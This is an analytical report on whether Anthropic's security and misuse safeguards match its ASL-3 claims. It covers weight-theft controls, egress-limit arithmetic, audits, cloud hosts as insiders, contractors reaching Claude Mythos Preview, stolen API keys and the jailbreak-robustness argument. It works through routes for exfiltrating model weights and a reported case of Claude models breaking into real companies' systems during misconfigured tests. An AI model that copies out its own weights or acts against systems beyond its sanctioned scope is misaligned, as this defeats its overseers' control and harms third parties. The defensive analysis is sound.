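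The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about measures. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories that make the most capable models must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The Code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. Other measures include training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and isolating models so they cannot copy out their own weights.

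The background checks apply to roughly the people whom Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes, including the engineer and the administrator. But the Code does not specify how capable or well placed an insider the defences must stop, and it allows other measures that achieve the same objectives. A company could vet every administrator, train the whole staff and isolate its models without claiming that these defences would stop a determined administrator.

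## Security controls, certifications and audits as evidence

Anthropic supports its theft claim mainly by describing its defences. In May 2025, it listed six attack vectors that it had planned against. Four are ways to get in: compromising an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with software or services the company depends on (a supply chain attack), breaking into an office or coercing staff, and attacking cloud servers. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access expands it until they can reach the weights. The sixth is exfiltration, which means getting the data out.

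An outsider usually has to break in, gain more access and then copy the weights out, so the company has several chances to stop the theft. It has fewer chances to stop an administrator with standing access to the weights, who only has to copy them out.

### How the main controls work

Suppose a criminal group emails an Anthropic engineer a link to a fake login page. Her account requires a hardware security key, a small device that responds only to the real site's address, so the fake page collects at most her password, which isn't enough to log in. If the email carries malware instead, binary allowlisting should stop it, because staff devices run only programs the company has approved.

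The group might still steal a session token, the digital pass that keeps the engineer logged in. But Anthropic's systems reject sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, so the token should be useless on the group's own computers. Privileged cloud sessions also require a new login every hour. The group would have to work through the engineer's laptop while she is logged in, get a second employee to approve access to the weights, and then move terabytes of data past a limit on outgoing traffic.

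These defences are among ten "notable" controls that Anthropic named in its February 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is, the August report names the same ten, with redacted caveats on six.

| Control | What it does | Main vector |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights | Exfiltration |
| Two-party control | Requires a second employee to approve access | Privilege escalation |
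| Binary allowlisting | Blocks unapproved programs on staff devices | Employee devices |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Employee devices |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems with weights | Employee devices |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone saving weights outside the company's perimeter | Exfiltration |
| Short privileged sessions | Limit how long a stolen cloud login works | Cloud servers |
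| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one area from reaching more sensitive ones | Privilege escalation |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | All six |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive requests from unapproved locations | Cloud servers |

Anthropic itself matched only a few controls to vectors, and the other entries in the last column are inferred from what each control does. None of the ten controls deals directly with office break-ins. Allowlisting helps a little with supply chain attacks, but not if an attacker has tampered with an approved program. In the May 2025 report, Anthropic described layered security and visitor management for its offices. To defend against supply chain attacks, it described scanning outside packages for known flaws and verifying signatures when it builds its own programs.

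Allowlisting also has a weakness at a company full of programmers, who have to run code they have just written. The approved list almost certainly includes tools that run any code they are given, and an intruder can use the same tools. Anthropic said only that allowlisting and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware".

Layering controls makes up for some of these weaknesses. If three controls each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But failures are often related. An attacker who takes over an account that can change security settings might switch off all three, and another might find a route that avoids them all.

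### What a list of controls leaves out

Anthropic said it had introduced "more than 100 new controls" for ASL-3. The number is hard to interpret, because a company can count one login system as a single control or as six. The total also matters less than the gaps in protection. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that security is fundamentally about "the strength of the weakest link".

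A control's name also doesn't show how much of the company it covers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team began a company-wide hardening effort in early April because exposure was growing faster than defences. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

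So at least some clusters had presumably allowed outgoing traffic unless a rule blocked it, even though Anthropic had listed limits on outgoing data among its protections since May 2025. Both can be true, because a network can cap the speed of outgoing traffic without blocking it by default, and Anthropic did not specify which of these clusters held weights. But a reader of the February list could not have known that any cluster lacked a restriction as basic as blocking outgoing traffic by default.

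The hardening probably made theft more difficult, and Anthropic clearly takes the problem seriously if it stopped most product work to fix its security. The pause also suggests that the defences it relied on in May 2025 were weaker than they sounded in the list. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a further list of security improvements by July 2027, and in October 2026 it added goals for physical security as it builds its own data centres.

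Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is honest, since attackers adapt, but it makes the promise one about the company's effort, whereas the ASL-3 claim is about whether attackers would fail.

Staffing is also a measure of effort. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security and "security-adjacent" roles, and it reported 5.2% in May 2025. At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, and reclassifying three of them would take the share below 5%. Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent", so outsiders can't tell whether the share exceeded 5% only because borderline roles were counted. The figure is still evidence that the company had a real security department. A series of such figures would be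 more useful, because a falling share at a company adding staff and data centres would be an early warning.

### How long a thief would need to copy the weights

Anthropic called its egress limits the most unusual of its new controls. How much time they buy depends on the size of the weights and the permitted rate:

t = size / rate

Anthropic has not published its bandwidth limits, so these figures are illustrative. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy out a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about 4.4 hours, short enough to finish overnight while most staff are away. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18.5 days.

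The limit defeats a theft when

size / rate > time to notice + time to stop the transfer.

A thief can make the transfer harder to notice by using only part of the permitted rate. Under the 10-megabit limit, a thief who used 5% of the allowance would need about a year. The best argument for a low limit is that it forces a thief to choose between a transfer that is easy to notice and one that must stay hidden for months.

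The argument depends on the size of the file, which the attacker can reduce. Engineers already compress language models to about a quarter of their size with little loss of quality, which would cut the 18.5 days to about 4.6. An attacker might compress them further, because he can spend weeks unpacking the file once, while a company needs its compressed model to run quickly. But models will probably keep growing, as RAND expected in 2024, and that favours the defender.

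The limit must also apply to the thief's total traffic. If each machine has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker who controls 100 machines can send a different piece of the model from each, bringing the total back to 1 gigabit per second. A model's size alone doesn't protect it, since thieves take terabytes from companies. Strike Graph, a compliance software company, reports that hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers.

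The calculation also assumes that a thief can move the weights out only over connections covered by the egress limit. A dishonest employee might instead carry a drive out of a data centre, or copy the weights to a private account with the same cloud provider, over links that the limit might not cover. Anthropic's storage restrictions address copying to a private account.

A less obvious way to steal the weights is through the servers that run Claude. These servers have to send answers to customers, so they can't be completely disconnected, and an attacker who controlled them could send out pieces of the weights disguised as answers. The post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total amount of data these servers can send. Ideally, the cap would be low enough to prevent theft even if an attacker fully controlled the servers, but high enough for normal business.

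Whether this works depends on how much text the developer sends. Suppose, for illustration, that its servers produce 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, or 400 gigabytes. An attacker who replaced every answer with stolen data could take a two-terabyte model in five days, but customers would notice immediately. Replacing only 1% of the answers would take 500 days. At this volume, the cap would not make theft impossible, but the attacker would have to control a large share of the traffic or stay undetected for a very long time.

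By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Pieces of a model disguised as outputs should fail that check, although an attacker might also try to compromise the checking system.

An air gap would reduce the network rate to zero. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to deploy some systems for running models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the physical security they would need.

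None of this protects the ideas behind a model, and the ASL-3 claim covers only weights. RAND has pointed out that insights about algorithms can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen, and stealing them requires moving very little data.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

In May 2025, Anthropic also listed several credentials from outside auditors, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI systems.

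| Credential | Who sets the scope | What the auditor tests | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The company describes the system and chooses among five categories of criteria, of which security is compulsory | Whether the company designed suitable controls and operated them | A past period, commonly 3 to 12 months |
| ISO 27001 | The company defines the scope of its security management system | Whether it assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and follows its own procedures | A three-year certificate with yearly checks |
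| ISO 42001 | The company defines the scope of its AI management system | Whether it manages the risks and effects of its AI systems in the same methodical way | A three-year certificate with yearly checks |

Much of a SOC 2 Type 2 audit is checking records. An auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts on time. Bastion's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* lists other SOC 2 criteria relevant to protecting weights, including monitoring for unusual behaviour, approving and testing changes, and assessing risks from suppliers. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, so Type 2 is stronger evidence.

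None of these audits tests whether a company can resist a specified tier of attacker. Each relies on the company's own assessment of its risks, so a firm that worries mainly about careless staff can earn the same certificate as one preparing for organised criminals. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews its access logs every week, as promised, without finding out whether those reviews would reveal a skilled intruder. ISO 42001 is the least relevant to theft of model weights, because it covers how a company governs its AI systems in general.

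Anthropic's weaker ASL-2 security standard, which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, already called for outside validation "like SOC 2 compliance". If the same audit report supports claims about stopping both opportunists and organised criminals, it can't be evidence that a company has moved from the lower level to the higher one.

The credentials also overlap. Anthropic's fourth, CSA STAR Level 2, adds a list of cloud security controls to a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit, so treating the four credentials as separate confirmations counts some of the same work twice.

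The scope of a certification or audit matters as much as the standard. Anthropic's May 2025 report does not specify which systems each credential covers. Customers mostly want assurance about their own data, so a company might have only its commercial product audited and leave out the research clusters where it trains new models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 and the two ISO standards. That wording commits the company to very little, though it doesn't withdraw the credentials.

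### The allegations about Delve

Certificates are also only as reliable as the people who issue them. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused Delve, a start-up that sold software to automate the paperwork for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, of faking compliance for its customers. DeepDelver alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks.

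The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included both credentials, far less than established auditors charge.

Delve denied issuing fake reports. According to TechInformed, Delve said that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Delve then offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

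The dispute became more serious when malware hit one of Delve's customers, LiteLLM, which makes popular open-source software for connecting to AI models. Apostol, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, described how the attackers got in through a compromised software dependency and harvested login details. LiteLLM was advertising SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 credentials at the time. Its chief executive, Dholakia, later announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that it would recertify through another compliance company and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM announced the new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

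Even honestly issued certificates might not have prevented the breach. A competent auditor would have checked that LiteLLM had a process for approving software updates, but a malicious update from a trusted supplier can be approved without anyone breaking a rule.

Companies with more established auditors get breached too. Okta, which manages logins for thousands of businesses, had a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification in 2023 when an intruder used a stolen credential to read files in its customer support system. The breach shows that a certified company can be vulnerable to a fairly ordinary attack. It doesn't prove that audits and certifications are useless, since certified companies might still suffer fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones.

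The allegations about Delve show how much a reader has to take on trust when a company names a credential without naming the auditor or the systems examined, though they are no reason to doubt Anthropic's auditors in particular. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones facing legal liability. Those companies could have asked for the full SOC 2 report, which describes the auditor's tests and any failures, but most readers of a safety case never see these reports because companies usually share them only under a confidentiality agreement.

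Certificates are still worth having. Many breaches start with an old account that nobody closed or a server that nobody updated, and regular audits push companies to fix such problems. A frontier developer that could not pass a SOC 2 audit would be very unlikely to stop a criminal group. Anthropic also offered certificates as only part of its case, listing them under "existing guidance" alongside its threat modelling, controls and testing. That is a fair answer to critics who say it relies on certificates, but the other evidence must still support the harder part of the claim, that skilled attackers would fail.

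### Penetration tests and security audits

The most relevant of that other evidence is penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. A good test can show whether the controls work together and whether an intruder can find a way in that nobody thought to protect.

The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to develop plans for three kinds of outside checking. Independent reviewers would validate its threat modelling, auditors would test whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and well-known expert red-teamers would carry out broad tests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that earlier outside audits of its initial ASL-3 design had "revealed important suggestions" for improvement. It also said it would continue to use penetration testers regularly to simulate attacks on the company.

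This is better evidence than a certificate, because the auditors examined the ASL-3 design itself and evidently found things to change. But Anthropic's report does not include what the auditors found, how long the testers worked, what access they started with, or whether any of them reached the weights. These details matter because a failed three-month attempt by experts to steal a model would strongly support the claim, while a two-week test of the company's website would be almost irrelevant. Publishing every weakness would help attackers, but Anthropic could disclose the length and goal of a test without helping them much.

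Even a clean result would need careful interpretation. Suppose attackers of a given skill have a chance p of succeeding each time they try. The chance that n independent tests all fail is

(1 − p)^n.

If five test attacks all fail, the probability p that an attack succeeds could still be as high as about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take about 60 failed attacks, and no company is likely to pay for 60 serious attempts on an unchanged system. The tests are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring how often an attacker would succeed. Testers provide more evidence when they explain why each attempt failed than when they report only the number of failures.

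Testers also work under limits that criminals don't face. They can't threaten an engineer's family or spend a year getting an accomplice hired. They usually have only weeks, while a criminal group can take as long as it likes. A company can compensate by giving testers a head start, such as a working employee laptop, and seeing how far they get.

Other industries test their security against specified kinds of attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, and stages mock assaults on each plant at least once every three years. The Bank of England's CBEST programme has testers imitate the hackers most likely to target a particular bank. RAND has studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries for lessons that could apply to AI developers.

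An AI developer could run a similar test without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic, for example, claims to stop roughly the attackers described in RAND's third tier. It could hire a team with comparable skill, give them several months and a realistic budget, and publish whether they reached the weights.

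## Cloud hosts, vendors and early-access partners

Many of the machines that run Claude belong to other companies, so a penetration test of Anthropic's own network would cover only some of the places where a thief could find the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models through its own service and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Azure. It also supplied Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer national security requests, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

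A server needs the weights in memory to answer a prompt, so each of these hosts has a copy on its machines. Other partners only have accounts, which let them send text to a model that runs elsewhere and get text back.

| Partner | What it has | Claim most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Machines that run the weights | Theft |
| Amazon's classified clouds | Machines that run Claude Gov for cleared users | Theft and misuse |
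| Data-labelling vendors | Accounts for contractors who write prompts and rate answers | Misuse |
| Outside evaluators | Accounts for testing, often with some safeguards off | Misuse |
| Early customers | Accounts for models that Anthropic has not released to everyone | Misuse |

The classified clouds probably protect the weights better than an ordinary data centre. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work inside an accredited network. But in February Anthropic did not monitor their use of Claude Gov, so its argument against misuse there depends almost entirely on the government's vetting.

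### What Anthropic requires of its hosts

Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic must document how its models meet every criterion even when they run in a partner's environment. The May 2025 report does not include that documentation. On theft, Anthropic provided one table row stating that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and listing nine examples, including multi-factor authentication, audit logging, penetration testing and protections against insiders.

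That row sets a requirement but doesn't show that any partner has met it. Anthropic did not specify who checks the partners or what happens if one falls short. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft almost certainly have all nine of the example controls in some form, but a host could have them all and still be unable to stop its own administrators. The list leaves out limits on outgoing data, the control that Anthropic considered its most unusual. The list is not exhaustive, so hosts may have such limits anyway, but an outsider can't tell.

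Anthropic reported that its classifier guards against misuse were consistent across environments, while offline monitoring and responses to new jailbreaks had "some technical implementation differences". However, traffic from data-labelling vendors ran without the biological classifiers until April 2026.

### The weakest host

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, started the November 2025 argument there over how many people count as sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) starts from the premise that the security of a model's weights is "at most as good as" that of the companies hosting them.

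The premise is right, and if anything it understates the problem, because each host is another chance for a thief. If host i has a chance pᵢ of losing the weights in a given year, and the hosts' failures are independent, then

P(theft from any host) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose three hosts each have a 0.5% chance of having the model weights stolen and a fourth has a 3% chance. The total risk is about 4.4%, which is higher than the weakest host's risk alone. Halving the risk at the three stronger hosts would lower the total to about 3.7%, while halving it at the weakest would lower it to about 3.0%. A developer that can't improve its weakest host might do better to stop using it.

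Habryka suspected that Microsoft was the weakest host. He published on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, and guessed in a postscript that many attackers without a state's abilities could now reach the weights. He stressed that he was not confident, and he based his guess on Microsoft's general reputation, not on evidence about the machines running Claude. There is some basis for that reputation, since the US Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in 2024, after hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials. But those hackers were state-backed, so their success is weak evidence that a criminal group could do the same.

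This was the least developed part of Habryka's post, but it may matter most for the ASL-3 claim. If a criminal gang broke into a badly defended host and stole the weights, the gang would clearly be within the claim's scope.

### Rival companies as hosts

Most of the post concerned theft by the hosts themselves. Anthropic's claim covers corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have Claude in their data centres and build their own AI models. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, because these companies could take the weights without much difficulty if a senior executive ordered it.

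He inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that the weights sit in many ordinary data centres. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter. A team acting on an executive's orders could edit a log, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new copy of Claude to a machine the team controlled. A competent team could then read the weights from that machine's memory.

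The main technical defence is confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach hardware that the host's administrators cannot read. Habryka pointed out that most of the measures in Anthropic's paper on confidential computing are not standard in data centres, and took the paper's timing as a sign that Anthropic's hosts had not fully adopted them. The state of the hardware supports his view, since the SL5 Task Force found that commercial chip makers do not try to defend against someone with physical access, which a host always has. Amazon and Google also design some of the chips that Claude runs on.

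Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether a host could extract the weights with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 amendment on insiders addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record. In the public part of that answer, Clinton addressed whether Anthropic had promised to prevent such a theft, but not whether the theft would succeed.

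Another Anthropic employee defended this reading, arguing that people at a host who have access to the relevant systems are insiders too. The employee cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which defines insiders by their authorised access rather than by who employs them. That is a normal usage among security specialists, but it fits Anthropic's policy badly, because the policy attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and covered partners' environments under a separate heading. Habryka also reported that 5 to 15 people he had asked, along with Claude and Gemini, shared his reading. That is weaker evidence, since he chose whom to ask and how.

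His best argument was that if access makes someone an excluded insider, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive, ask them not to use the file, and still comply with its policy. On the employee's reading, Anthropic's claim covers fewer people each time it adds a host, because everyone at the host who gets access is excluded.

Habryka seems right about the wording, but on either reading no one should rely on the claim as protection against a host that decides to steal the weights. If the host's staff count as outsiders, the claim covers them, but Anthropic has published little evidence that its defences would stop them. If they count as insiders, the claim leaves out the ones best placed to steal the weights.

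### Would a host steal the weights?

Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk within a year.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high. He argued that the theft would be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that Microsoft would lose far more by being caught than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude made that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value (30% × 10%), so the theft would pay only if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value.

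Habryka compared such a theft to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which cost Volkswagen about a third of its market value within days of becoming public in 2015. By that comparison, the theft would roughly break even for shareholders. It would be much worse for the executives, who would risk prison for a gain that goes mostly to other people. Amazon and Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they would be stealing from a company they partly owned. But Habryka's point was that Volkswagen's staff committed their fraud anyway.

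At this level of capability, the Anthropic employee was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and did not think theft by a host would appreciably increase the relevant risks. As with the amendment on insiders, this view is reasonable for weapons but much less reassuring for models that can speed up AI research.

Habryka thought Anthropic's commitments had been unrealistically aggressive, without calling the company reckless. He suggested an explicit exception for the major hosts, or at least a definition of "insider", and the employee agreed to push for a clarification. Three months later, in the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still claimed to protect against corporate espionage, and the report's appendix on weight security did not specify whether a host's staff count as insiders. An explicit exception would do Anthropic little harm beyond some embarrassment,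 and readers would know what the company was promising.

OpenAI rents much of its computing from Microsoft and other companies, so a similar argument applies to its weights. Google faces less of this problem because it runs Gemini mostly in its own data centres.

### How contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic pays people to create and annotate some of its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Many of them work for outside vendors. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few vendor contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send prompts to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking abilities.

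According to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 Risk Report, the route was open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of those weeks, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. ai.rud.is adds that the access ran through the vendor environment, not the customers' production service.

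Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but the unauthorised use had already lasted two weeks, and an outsider brought it to an end. The incident is good evidence that Anthropic can shut down a route once someone points it out, but it is also evidence that the company could miss unauthorised use of one of its most sensitive models for weeks.

Press reports describe what is probably the same incident somewhat differently. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a security vendor's post that draws on Bloomberg and TechCrunch, attributes the access to members of a private Discord channel that tracks unreleased AI models, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used shared accounts and keys belonging to authorised contractors, along with their knowledge of how Anthropic formats its models' web addresses. A source told Bloomberg that they wanted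 to "play around with new models, not wreak havoc".

The accounts disagree about how the group got in and who was involved. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a vendor environment, but that doesn't settle either question. If the press version is right, hobbyists with one well-placed friend reached a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. It was lucky that they meant no harm, because the same route would have worked for people who did.

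The incident does not count against the theft claim, because the weights never left Anthropic's control. It does count against the misuse claim, and in a way that tests of jailbreaks would not reveal. The contractors did not need a jailbreak to get past the biological classifiers, because those classifiers were off. An attacker who wants unguarded help therefore has a third route besides a jailbreak and a stolen copy:

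P(unguarded help) ≤ P(lasting jailbreak) + P(access to a stolen copy) + P(access to a hosted model with its guards off).

Checking who has accounts and keeping safeguards on for everyone who doesn't need them off both reduce the third term, but better classifiers do not. The ASL-3 standard partly covers this, since it lets Anthropic give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance. The contractors had got past the vetting, and the monitoring did not catch them.

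Unauthorised use of a hosted model is much less serious than theft of its weights. Anthropic can cancel an access key, leaving the attacker with only the answers already received, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

### Stolen keys and misconfigured tests

Outside evaluators are attractive targets because they often need models without the usual safeguards to measure their capabilities. In 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and used up about $600,000 worth of AI credits (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026). A later campaign failed to reach METR's internal data.

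The size of the bill from a stolen key is a poor guide to the danger. A key to an ordinary model with safeguards mostly gives a thief free computing, while even a few dollars' worth of access to a model without them could be more dangerous. But heavy use can also help a thief train an imitation of the model. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough volume for such an attack to count as successful, provided the imitation improves on high-risk tests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, $600,000 would buy 12 billion tokens, or 1.2 million for each of those transcripts.

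Microsoft described a similar case in a lawsuit made public in January 2025. It accused a group of stealing API keys from customers of its Azure cloud, using them to generate harmful images with OpenAI's models, and selling the access to others. The group used the models on Microsoft's servers and did not take the weights, so this case also concerns misuse rather than weight theft.

A partner can cause a security incident even without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

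Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The blogger thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) objected that Anthropic had noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Both security claims assume that a partner's environment is set up as the developer believes, and these cases make that harder to trust. They don't refute either claim, because no outsider stole weights or sought dangerous help.

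### Early customers

Anthropic offered its models with the strongest hacking abilities to selected partners first, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them. According to Forrester, Claude Mythos 5 went to members of the Glasswing project, the US government and approved biology researchers, with safeguards lifted in some areas. The public got Fable 5, which is the same model with its safeguards on.

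These partners are probably more trustworthy than the average customer, but their access is also more valuable to a thief. If 50 partners each had a 1% chance of losing a key in a year, the chance of at least one losing a key would be about 39%. The harm would then depend on how quickly someone noticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason Anthropic is moving to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which some customers will dislike because they had arranged for it to keep nothing.

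Restricting access to Mythos 5 does little to protect its weights, because Fable 5 has the same weights. Anyone who stole them from a machine serving Fable 5 to the public would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers that separate the two products.

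## The written argument that misuse safeguards are sufficient

Most people use Claude through an ordinary account, where classifier guards are the main obstacle to getting help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these guards, together with the safeguards around them, met the company's ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic published a redacted version in May 2025 and reused most of the argument in its February 2026 Risk Report.

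### The seven criteria

Anthropic has to meet seven criteria before it can claim that a model is robust to persistent misuse.

| Criterion | What Anthropic must show | What it published in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model | A summary; the details are internal |
| Defence in depth | Each layer can catch attempts that get past the one before | Refusal training, then classifier guards, then ways to learn of jailbreaks |
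| Red teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Results on earlier classifiers and on pre-release ones |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to the danger | A plan: often 1–10 days, but weeks or months for deep flaws |
| Monitoring | It has specified in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk | A list of things to watch |
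| Trusted users | Other controls make up for any safeguards it removes | A short description of its vetting |
| Partner environments | Models meet the other criteria on other companies' systems | Nothing; the documentation is confidential |

The secrecy about threat modelling matters most, because the other criteria depend on the threat model. Red-teamers can test whether a filter blocks the questions on their list, but not whether the list contains the right questions. Anthropic named two of the outside groups it consulted, Deloitte and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, but readers still have to trust that the list is right.

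By February 2026, Anthropic had described one check on partner environments. It regularly sends identical test prompts to Claude on its own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, and verifies that the safeguards block the same content on all three. The description leaves out Microsoft's cloud, which also offered Claude by then.

Only the monitoring criterion could have made the whole argument testable. Anthropic promised to watch for leaked credentials, public jailbreaks and changes in how long an attacker would need the model, and to take corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that mattered. But it set almost no thresholds above which any of these would be too high. The main exception is a forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available. Anthropic also described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments.

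### What counts as robust

Anthropic decided that being "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse meant identifying the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. It chose this qualitative test because there are no real-world statistics for calculating the risk.

Anthropic acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm or safeguards that never fail. It argued that its policy plainly allows for some jailbreaks, since one criterion covers fixing them, and calls for proportionate measures.

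Anthropic's general reading of the standard, that safeguards must be a significant obstacle, answers anyone who demands perfection, but it is less convincing on how big an obstacle must be to count as significant. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak for an AI model, so nearly any working filter would have been a big improvement. The red-teaming criterion is also stricter than this reading. It requires that attackers be "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently, so a filter could be a significant obstacle and still fail.

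Anthropic measured harm more strictly than the red-teaming criterion required. The criterion allows comparison with rivals' current models, but in a footnote Anthropic defined harm as the increase over a world where attackers had only the tools available in 2023. Under that definition, a company can't justify its model's risks by showing that another model released since 2023 is equally dangerous.

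The claim has become more ambitious since then. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had made a strong enough case that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about outcomes, whereas in May 2025 the company claimed only to have put obstacles in the way. The supporting argument is largely the same, so it now has to justify a stronger claim.

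### Does an attacker need weeks of help?

Anthropic assumes that a novice trying to build a biological weapon would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months. It reasons that the work takes that long, and that a beginner whose experiment fails in week five will need to ask what went wrong.

The focus on universal jailbreaks follows from this, because a jailbreak that yields only one answer leaves the beginner stuck at the next problem. Anthropic's main analysis provisionally excluded threats that don't involve weeks of interaction.

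Anthropic acknowledged the argument's weak point, which is that someone might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out alone over several months. It said it was not confident how likely this was, but thought that a person with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. It repeated both points in February 2026 and added that its safeguards also try to block short conversations.

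The blogger thezvi agrees that long access is worse than short access, but thinks one conversation could still make a big difference. A would-be attacker may have most of the necessary skills and be missing only one or two things, which the model could supply in a single conversation.

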